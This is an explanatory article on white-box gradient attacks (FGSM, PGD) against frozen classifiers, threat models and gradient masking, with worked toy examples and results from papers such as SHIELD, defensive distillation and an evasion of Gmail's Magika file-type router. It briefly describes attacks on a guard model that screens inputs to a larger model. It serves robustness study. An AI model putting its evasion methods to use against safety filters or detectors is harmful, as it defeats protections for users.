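# Gradient masking and the limits of white-box gradient attacks on frozen neural networks

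## How a gradient attack finds an error in a trained network

A white-box gradient attack searches for inputs on which a trained neural network gives a wrong answer. The attacker reads the network's architecture and weights, uses them to compute how the output responds to small changes in the input, and then changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The weights are frozen, so only the input changes. Researchers run these attacks mainly to test networks. If a strong attack finds no errors, that is some evidence that the network is robust, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack also fails when something in the network makes the gradients useless without removing the errors, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

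*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for the inputs that such attacks produce. It used optimisation to search for them and found one for every image tried. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the images were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while optimised changes about one sixteenth the size reduced it to 0%. Errors of this kind are hard to find by chance but easy to find with the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the input.

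### Two gradients of one function

An image classifier is a function. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and combines it with its weights θ to produce one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

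pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual measure of how wrong the network is on an input is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p falls towards zero.

This loss depends on the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training holds the examples fixed and moves the weights a little way against the weight gradient, which lowers the loss. An attack raises the loss by keeping the weights fixed and moving the input along the input gradient. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, computes both gradients, so anyone with the tools to train a network can also attack it.

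A linear classifier with two inputs can illustrate the attack. Its score is z = w·x with w = (3, −2), and it outputs +1 if z is positive and −1 otherwise. With a single score, softmax reduces to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for class +1, and the loss on an input whose true class is +1 is log(1 + e^(−z)). The input x = (1.0, 0.5) has true class +1 and score z = 3 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the classifier labels it correctly, with a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

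The slope of the loss with respect to z at this point is −1/(1 + e²), or about −0.12. Multiplying it by x gives the gradient with respect to the weights, about (−0.12, −0.06), which training would use. Multiplying it by w gives the gradient with respect to the input, about (−0.36, 0.24). An attacker can see from the signs that the loss rises when the first input goes down and the second goes up.

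### How much the attacker may change

A test must limit how much the attacker can change an input, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured in a chosen norm, usually L∞ or L2. The L∞ norm of a change δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, which are typical for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes.

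An adversarial example is an input x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that the network misclassifies. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) also require that the network classified the unchanged x correctly.

An attack budget means little without its norm, because the norm can determine whether the attack succeeds. In the small classifier, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker lower z by up to 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5, which is enough to push it from 2 to below zero. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a drop of at most 0.5 × √13, about 1.8, so z stays above zero and the answer stays right.

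### One step: FGSM

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, y is the true class, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. Every coordinate moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. The change in loss is then the dot product of δ with the gradient, and under an L∞ limit that dot product is largest when every coordinate of δ has size ε and the same sign as the corresponding gradient entry.

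For the small classifier, the gradient signs are (−1, +1), so a step of 0.5 moves the input from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0). The new score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.0 = −0.5, changing the answer from +1 to −1, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97. This classifier is a logistic regression model, for which Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the L∞ budget increases the loss more. They also ran FGSM on a logistic regression model trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

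Images are especially vulnerable to gradient attacks because they have many coordinates. If the weights have an average size m and the input has n coordinates, changing each coordinate by ε can move a linear score by ε × m × n. The effect grows with n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

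A deep network is not linear, though, so the gradient at x gives the slope only at x. One full-sized step may overshoot the error or land where the slope has changed direction. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. In the L∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

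x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For L∞ this amounts to clipping: any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. For L2 the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it has grown longer. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs, since going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.)

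With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the first PGD step on the small classifier leads to (0.7, 0.8), where z = 0.5 and the answer is still right. The second step would lead to (0.4, 1.1), which is 0.6 away from the start in both coordinates, so the projection moves it back to (0.5, 1.0), where z = −0.5. FGSM reached the same point in one step, and PGD offers no improvement over it on a linear model.

On a deep network, taking repeated gradient steps often helps a lot, and the starting point matters because the loss surface has many separate peaks. The attacker can start at x or at a random point within the budget. With random restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points and counts the input as broken if any run produces an error. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the runs ended at different peaks of very similar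 height. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they granted that some isolated higher peak could exist.

Gradient attacks easily find errors in ordinary networks. When Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50, a common classifier for full-sized photographs, at an L∞ budget of 4/255, the median image was misclassified after three steps.

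### Training against the attack

Adversarial training, the standard defence, runs an attack such as PGD against the network's current weights throughout training and teaches the network to classify the resulting examples correctly. It aims to remove the errors within the perturbation budget, so it does not depend on hiding the gradients that lead to them.

Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as one nested problem: minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all permitted δ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 8 pixel steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for signs of hidden gradients in this defence, found none, and measured a similar accuracy of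 47%.

Larger networks and synthetic training images have since raised accuracy under attack considerably. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% at 8/255 and 95.76% on unchanged images, so an attacker with this small budget still causes new errors on about 21 of every 100 test images. The defence also has drawbacks that nobody has removed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over between kinds of attack.

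### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

All these percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The ideal measure would be the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing that exactly for a deep network is generally intractable, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. These include both robust inputs and inputs whose adversarial examples the attack failed to find, so the count can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. If an attack succeeds on a share E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust, as Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) note in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. A lower bound requires certified robustness, meaning proof that no permitted change alters the answer. The two bounds can differ considerably. For one of their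 networks, the upper bound was 48% and the best proof covered 36%.

So finding an error proves that the network is not robust at that input, but how strongly a failed search supports robustness depends on how good the search was. Suppose a tester attacks the small classifier by drawing points at random from the L∞ box of size 0.5 around (1.0, 0.5). The points with a negative score fill a triangle in one corner with 1/48 of the box's area. Twenty random draws would all miss the triangle about two times in three, and the tester would then report that the input is robust, even though a single gradient step finds an error.

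The same thing happens, less starkly, with better attacks. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits (the MNIST benchmark) at an L∞ budget of 0.3, changing nothing but the effort they put into the search:

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
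| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The gap was wider on their CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

Running PGD for more steps does not always help. Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle. A step carries the point outside the budget, the projection returns it, and eventually the point lands exactly where it has been before. It then repeats the same moves for the remaining iterations, which are wasted. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also attributed PGD's failures to the fixed step size, along with the cross-entropy loss. To address this, they developed AutoAttack, which combines two improved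 versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 of the classifiers, the drop was more than 10%.

For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, the bound from plain PGD is often fairly tight. Doldo and colleagues report that on full-sized photographs it is typically within 1% of the bound from the ensemble, which takes much more computation. Larger overestimates of robustness tend to occur when someone adds a component to the network. The top two entries in the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, were an example in April 2026. First place went to an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues,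 2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The second-place entry was the same network with an extra operation inserted after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. An attack that used a smooth stand-in for the gradient of the inserted operation then lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

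## Stating what is fixed, what the attacker can read and what the attacker can change

In the RobustBench example, the inserted operation raised the network's score under the standard attack, but not under an attack that accounted for the operation. Which score tests the robustness claim depends on what the attacker may know and do under that claim. A tester should settle this before running any attack by writing a threat model, which states the conditions under which someone claims that a system is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It adds that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

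### The attacker's goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so succeeding at one is more impressive. Athalye and colleagues point out that it is harder for a defender to argue that untargeted attacks fail than to argue that targeted ones do.

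Some attackers gain only from certain errors. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building, who gains nothing from being mistaken for someone without access. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the useful error is a false alarm. The attacker alters harmless images so that a guard model, which screens what users send to a larger model, flags them as unsafe and refuses the request.

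### Reading everything, changing only the input

In the core case, the attacker can read the whole network but change only its input, as in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). *Spartan Networks* (2018) describes this attacker as someone with read-only access to a badly protected file of weights. "Frozen-parameter" accurately describes this setting but does not appear to be a standard name for it. Researchers usually say "white-box". When they write "frozen", they often mean that the defender has chosen to leave the main model unchanged, as in *RedVisor* (2026), a defence for language models that adds a small component to the main model.

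"White-box" describes what the attacker can read, but not what the attacker can change. The "dynamic white-box" attacker in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) also alters the network's intermediate values, and the white-box attacker in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) modifies the stored weights. A threat model for frozen weights should explicitly rule out changes to either.

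A threat model should also specify which part of the input the attacker controls. The attacker in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* controls an image but not the text that a user will send with it, so the altered image has to work with many unknown texts. In malware detection, PGD can change the numerical features that a detector computes from a program, but a real attacker has to change the program itself and keep it working. A small change to the features may not correspond to any working program.

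The perturbation budget also restricts the attacker, but this restriction is contested. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers have to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, can crop or re-film the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. Carlini and colleagues accept that small-perturbation tests do not closely match real threats. They defend the tests by arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although passing proves much less.

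### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually label the attacker's knowledge white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they use these labels inconsistently. The grey-box attacker in *Spartan Networks* typically knows the architecture but not the weights. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018), the grey-box attacker has the weights and lacks only some secret data that the defence uses like a password. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image before classifying it. Its "black-box" attacker can use the classifier's gradients but doesn't know that the defence exists, which this report calls a defence-oblivious attack.

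For this reason Athalye and colleagues gave up on the labels and listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- **The architecture and the weights.** With both, the attacker can compute gradients.
- **The training algorithm and the training data.** These let the attacker train a similar network and try a transfer attack.
- **The randomness at test time.** The attacker may know the values that the system draws, or only the distribution it draws them from. Their own white-box attacker knows the defence and the distribution but not the values.
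- **Query access, if the weights are secret.** The attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the logits, or only the top label.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" argues that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. It also rejects artificial limits on computation, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, because a defence that only slows the search does not make the model more robust.

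*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, formally ranks the kinds of access an attacker can have. One kind ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Full access to the model ranks above access to its logits, which ranks above access to its labels. But many kinds of access can't be ranked against each other. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the defence is neither stronger nor weaker than one who knows the defence but lacks the weights, so a system that withstands one may still fail against the other.

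A well-informed attacker does not always use a strong attack. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) tested a defence that combines many classifiers, each trained on differently transformed images, against attackers at four levels of knowledge. Their best-informed attacker, the white-box one, generated adversarial examples with FGSM, the one-step method.

### One defence, several attackers

SHIELD, a 2018 defence for photograph classifiers, shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. It compresses each image with JPEG, choosing the compression level at random for each small block, and takes a majority vote among four networks trained on JPEG images. The evaluation assumed an attacker who knew the networks' architecture but not their weights or the defence. The reported drop in accuracy under this attack was 16.3%, compared with 57.19% for an undefended network.

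Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) then tested SHIELD against better-informed attackers in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Most of this team had also worked on the original. They attacked 1,000 photographs with 20 steps of targeted PGD at an L∞ budget of 16/255. For each photograph, the target was the class to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack | Share given the attacker's chosen class |
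|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and defence, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything, including all weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The attacker without SHIELD's weights trained four substitute networks on JPEG images and transferred the attack from them. Knowing about the defence was enough to lower SHIELD's accuracy by a further 17 points. When the attacker had the weights of one of SHIELD's four networks, accuracy was only slightly lower, averaging 20.3%. It collapsed when the attacker had the weights of all four.

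The choice of attack goal also affects how robust a defense appears. If Cornelius and colleagues had reported only how often the attacker obtained the chosen class, SHIELD would have appeared to withstand every attacker without access to the weights, even though its accuracy had already fallen by two thirds.

Not all of these results count against the original claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. The attacks that assume more knowledge than that model allows show instead that SHIELD's protection depended heavily on secrecy, which someone deciding whether to deploy it would need to know.

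### Frozen weights do not make a fixed function

SHIELD's four networks have frozen weights, yet the same photograph can get different answers on different runs, because the compression is random. To keep track of such things, it helps to write the deployed system as a function of everything its answer depends on:

answer = F(x, r, s)

The deployed system computes F(x, r, s), where x is the input, r is the random draw, and s is the state, which is anything that comes from other inputs, such as stored examples, running averages or the rest of the batch. The weights θ are part of F. The network alone computes a simpler function f(x), and a standard gradient attack uses the gradient of f. An attack on f tests the deployed system only if F(x, r, s) = f(x) for every r and s. This equality can fail in several ways even when θ is frozen.

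The simplest way for a system F to differ from the network f inside it is to have an added stage. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) distinguishes the "victim network" from the "victim system", which is the network together with its defences. If the system denoises every image first, F may still be fixed, but it is a different function from f and has different gradients.

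A system that uses randomness can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the small classifier from before adds a random number r, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, to its score. The unchanged input has a score of 2 before r is added, so the answer is always right. The FGSM input has a score of −0.5, so the answer is right only when r is above 0.5 and wrong three times in four. The threat model has to define whether that counts as a successful attack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, they counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong on ten draws out of ten, and they still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

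An attacker can also exploit a model whose output for one input depends on other inputs. Suppose the small classifier instead subtracts s, the average score of the earlier inputs. If that average is 2.5, the unchanged input x scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and is misclassified. An attacker who can send the earlier inputs may therefore cause an error at x without changing x, and a perturbation budget for x alone does not limit that attacker.

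Some systems go further and change θ during use. Test-time adaptation, for example, updates parameters from incoming inputs, so weights that an attacker copied earlier may be out of date. *A Research Agenda* (2019) presents "white fading to black box" as a hope for future defences. The attacker would know the model completely at one moment, then rapidly lose that knowledge as unpredictable updates accumulate. The paper reports that the simple dynamic defence it describes fails against a white-box attacker.

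The copy that the tester attacks may also differ from the deployed one by accident. In the SHIELD re-test, adversarial images failed against the publicly released code but worked against another implementation with the same compression and weights. The released code cropped every image to its centre, a step meant for training that was still on during evaluation, and the original attacks had not accounted for it. With the cropping disabled, the images fooled the released code too. Further experiments showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness.

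### Who commits first

In adversarial training, the minimum over θ and the maximum over δ also imply that the defender fixes the weights first and the attacker then chooses the perturbation knowing those weights.

A small game shows why the order matters. The defender can choose network A or network B, and the attacker has two perturbations, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker picks the perturbation that fools the chosen network and always wins. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender picks the other network and always wins. For any loss L,

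max over δ of (min over θ of L) ≤ min over θ of (max over δ of L)

so moving second never hurts.

Gilmer and colleagues note that a method of generating adversarial examples that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a model to classify or detect them. A defence-oblivious attack leaves the attacker in this weak position with respect to the defence, because the attacker chooses the perturbation without taking the defence into account. Stopping such an attack is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who chooses the perturbation after the defence is fixed.

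A published defence counts as fixed because anyone can study it and then design an attack, while its designers cannot change it in response without making it a different defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, and they ask for a new attack whenever the defence changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which attacks defences for language models, is named after this order. The operator of a live service can change the system after an attack, but attackers can probe each new version once it is running.

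### How much knowledge to assume

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, designers of secure systems assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and rely only on a small secret, such as a key. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the principle to criticise an earlier evaluation that applied a test-time defence during testing but left it out of the attack. It calls that threat model unrealistic because the designs of standardised compression methods are public.

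Many developers publish their models' weights, which gives attackers full access. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper about attacks on the privacy of training data, lists insiders, debugging or evaluation interfaces, and outside auditors as other routes to full access.

Gmail, for example, uses a neural network called Magika to identify the file types of attachments and send each file to the right malware scanner. Google had also released Magika publicly. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, sent samples through Gmail and confirmed that the production version behaved like the public one. Because the two had the same weights, anyone could run a full white-box attack on Gmail's router. By changing 13 bytes without breaking the file, Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files. They also sent a malicious PDF through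 Gmail to their own account after removing its file extension.

A second reason to assume an informed attacker holds even if nothing leaks. A model that is robust against an attacker with full knowledge is also robust against any attacker who knows less, provided the goal and the permitted changes are the same. The reverse does not hold. One white-box result can therefore cover many weaker attackers, but only if the model is actually robust. If the white-box attack failed because of gradient masking, a less informed attacker who never computes gradients may still succeed.

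The argument for assuming a less informed attacker is that many attackers do know less. *Divided We Fall* (2025) goes further and states that real-world adversaries cannot get white-box access. The Gmail case contradicts that claim, but many companies do keep their weights on their own servers. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that very few real adversaries are known to have used gradient attacks to cause harm through a production system, mainly because easier methods usually exist.

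In their experiments, keeping the weights secret reduced the attacker's success rate. Changing 10 bytes succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker had the real weights, but 35% of the time when the attacker had only a substitute network trained with a different random seed. Much of that protection disappeared once the attacker trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Google later deployed a version with private weights and an additional defence. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum similarly found, across the attacks they surveyed, that information about the training data or the training process can largely make up for not having the weights.

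Assuming a limited attacker can be reasonable, but the defender should state what is secret and explain why it will stay secret. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh random draws meet both requirements. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Secret weights are hard to replace because the network must be retrained, and the Gmail experiments suggest that an attacker may not need them. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for basing a claim on an attacker who doesn't know that there is a defence.

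A tester can report results for more than one attacker, as the SHIELD re-test did. These should always include the result for the fully informed attacker, because it will still apply if the secret gets out.

### A threat model filled in

Athalye and colleagues give a one-sentence example of a complete claim, which states an accuracy, a norm, a budget and "full white-box access". That is enough for a fixed function, but a system with a random component needs a few more lines. The example below is for an imaginary classifier that adds random noise to each image before a frozen network classifies it.

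| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System F | Noise stage followed by the network, version 1.0; the same code and weights in the test and in service |
| Weights θ | Frozen; no updates in use |
| Random draw r | Fresh Gaussian noise for every image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 |
| State s | None; the system processes each image alone and stores nothing |
| Goal | Any wrong class |
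| Knowledge | Architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, noise stage and noise distribution; not the values drawn |
| Capability | One change to the pixels of each image, at most 8/255 in L∞, with all values staying between 0 and 1; no access to the weights in memory, the intermediate values or the random number generator |
| Effort | No cap on gradient steps, restarts or queries |
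| Order of play | The defender releases version 1.0, then the attacker designs the attack; any later version needs a new test |
| Rule for success | The system gives a wrong answer on more than 50 of 100 fresh draws |
| Claim | The attacker fails on at least 60% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| What would refute it | Any attack within these limits that succeeds on more than 4,000 of the images |

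## How a network can hide its gradient without becoming robust

An attacker who can read every weight and take unlimited gradient steps may still find none of a network's many errors. Multiplying the small classifier's score by 100, so that it computes 100 × (3x₁ − 2x₂), is enough to produce this result. The answer depends only on whether the score is positive, so every input gets the same answer as before, and every adversarial example still works.

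The gradient, however, is now almost zero. At (1.0, 0.5) the score is 200, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e²⁰⁰), or about −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. Multiplying by the new weights, (300, −200), gives an input gradient of about (−4 × 10⁻⁸⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵). The signs are still correct, but neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both entries as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the input. PGD started from the same point doesn't change it either, no matter how many steps it takes.

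But the old step of 0.5, to (0.5, 1.0), still produces a wrong answer. The score there is −50, and the stored loss rises from zero to 50. Misclassified points still fill 1/48 of the box around the input. FGSM would work here with a careful calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, which can hold numbers down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, but it would fail again if the score were multiplied by 1,000 instead of 100.

### Where the term comes from

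The term "gradient masking" goes back to work by Nicolas Papernot and co-authors. Athalye and colleagues trace it to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a 2016 preprint by Papernot, Jha and colleagues that became a conference paper in 2017. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues credit a different Papernot paper from 2016.

Papernot and colleagues use "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Its output is constant within a region and jumps at the border, so an attacker has no slope to follow. But hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not make it less sensitive. An attacker can build a smooth imitation of the classifier and attack that, and the resulting inputs often fool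 the original. Papernot and colleagues built their imitation by training a substitute network on the labels that the defended model returned.

Two years later, Athalye and colleagues distinguished masking that a network learns during training from masking caused by the defence's design. They called the second kind "obfuscated gradients" because the designer has obscured the gradient, intentionally or not. They described three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and found at least one of them in seven of the nine defences they re-tested.

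### How a defence obfuscates the gradient

A shattered gradient is nonexistent or incorrect, and the simplest cause is rounding. If a stage in front of the original small classifier rounds each input to the nearest 0.5, the slope of that stage is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so the zero from the rounding stage makes the whole product zero, and the attacker gets a gradient of (0, 0). Rounding leaves the points (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0) unchanged, so moving between them still causes the error. A threshold that turns every pixel black or white hides the gradient in the same way, because its slope is also zero except at a single jump.

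Software can break the gradient even without rounding. Backpropagation covers only the operations that the software library recorded on the forward pass. If a defence sends the image through an outside program, such as an ordinary JPEG encoder, the recording stops there, and the library either raises an error or returns no gradient for the input. An attack script that treats the missing gradient as zero will finish without finding an adversarial example.

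A gradient break in only part of the system is harder to notice. If the rounding applies only to the first input, the attacker gets a gradient of (0, 0.24) instead of (−0.36, 0.24). FGSM then moves to (1.0, 1.0), where the score is 1 and the answer is still right. The attack has failed, but it appears to have run normally.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Backpropagation gives the gradient for one random draw, and the next draw can have a different one. Suppose the small classifier randomly swaps its two inputs half the time, as a crude version of a defence that randomly shifts an image before classifying it. The input (0.4, 0.4), with true class +1, has a score of 0.4 either way. An attacker following the gradient would lower the first input and raise the second if there was no swap, but would do the opposite if there was one.

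An attacker with a budget of 0.5 who uses the unswapped gradient reaches (−0.1, 0.9). The score there is −2.1 without the swap and 2.9 with it, so the system is wrong only half the time. PGD with a fresh draw at each step moves back and forth along the same line and does no better. But lowering both inputs by 0.5 gives a score of −0.1 with or without the swap, so the system is always wrong. An attacker can find this direction from the average of the two gradients, but not from either one alone. EOT, the standard repair, averages the gradient over draws.

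Vanishing and exploding gradients typically come from long chains of computation. Suppose a defence cleans each image by running it through a network 50 times, using each output as the next input. For backpropagation, this is a single network 50 times as deep. If every pass multiplies the gradient by 0.1, a gradient of about 1 shrinks to about 10⁻⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a factor of 10 per pass, it grows to about 10⁵⁰, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic and is stored as infinity. Later operations can turn this into an invalid value.

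The classifier with the multiplied score loses its gradient without a long chain, because its output is saturated. The probability of class +1 is so close to one that small changes in the input barely affect it. This case also overlaps with shattered gradients, because Athalye and colleagues count numerical instability as a cause of them, and the final rounding to zero is a numerical failure.

### Defensive distillation

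The best-known defence to fail in this way reached saturation through training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing networks, in which a small network learns from the output probabilities of a large one. In their version, both networks have the same architecture, and the aim is robustness rather than a smaller size. Both use a softmax with an extra constant T, called the temperature:

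pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network in the usual way, but at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
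4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack some of them had developed earlier, now usually called JSMA. It uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes each by a large amount. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 input values. With T at 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unchanged images moved by less than 1.4 percentage points.

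They also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 images with distillation, compared with 8 without it. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around its data, so an attacker would need a larger change to fool it. They wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

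"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" explains the smoothness of distilled networks without accounting for how training changes the logits. It shows that for fixed logits, raising the softmax temperature T makes the outputs less sensitive to the input. It then supposes that the weights retain this low sensitivity after T returns to 1, though it notes that this needs further analysis. But a network trained at a higher temperature learns larger differences between its logits. Suppose it has to learn probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two classes. At a temperature of 1, the logits must differ by about 3.9. At a temperature of 100, the softmax divides the difference by 100, so the logits must differ by about 389. That difference remains when the temperature returns to 1, and the second probability drops from 0.02 to about 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

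The distilled network is therefore much like the small classifier with its score multiplied by 100. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) confirmed this by summing the absolute values of each image's logits. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains, the probabilities of the wrong classes were usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them, and therefore the gradient, to zero.

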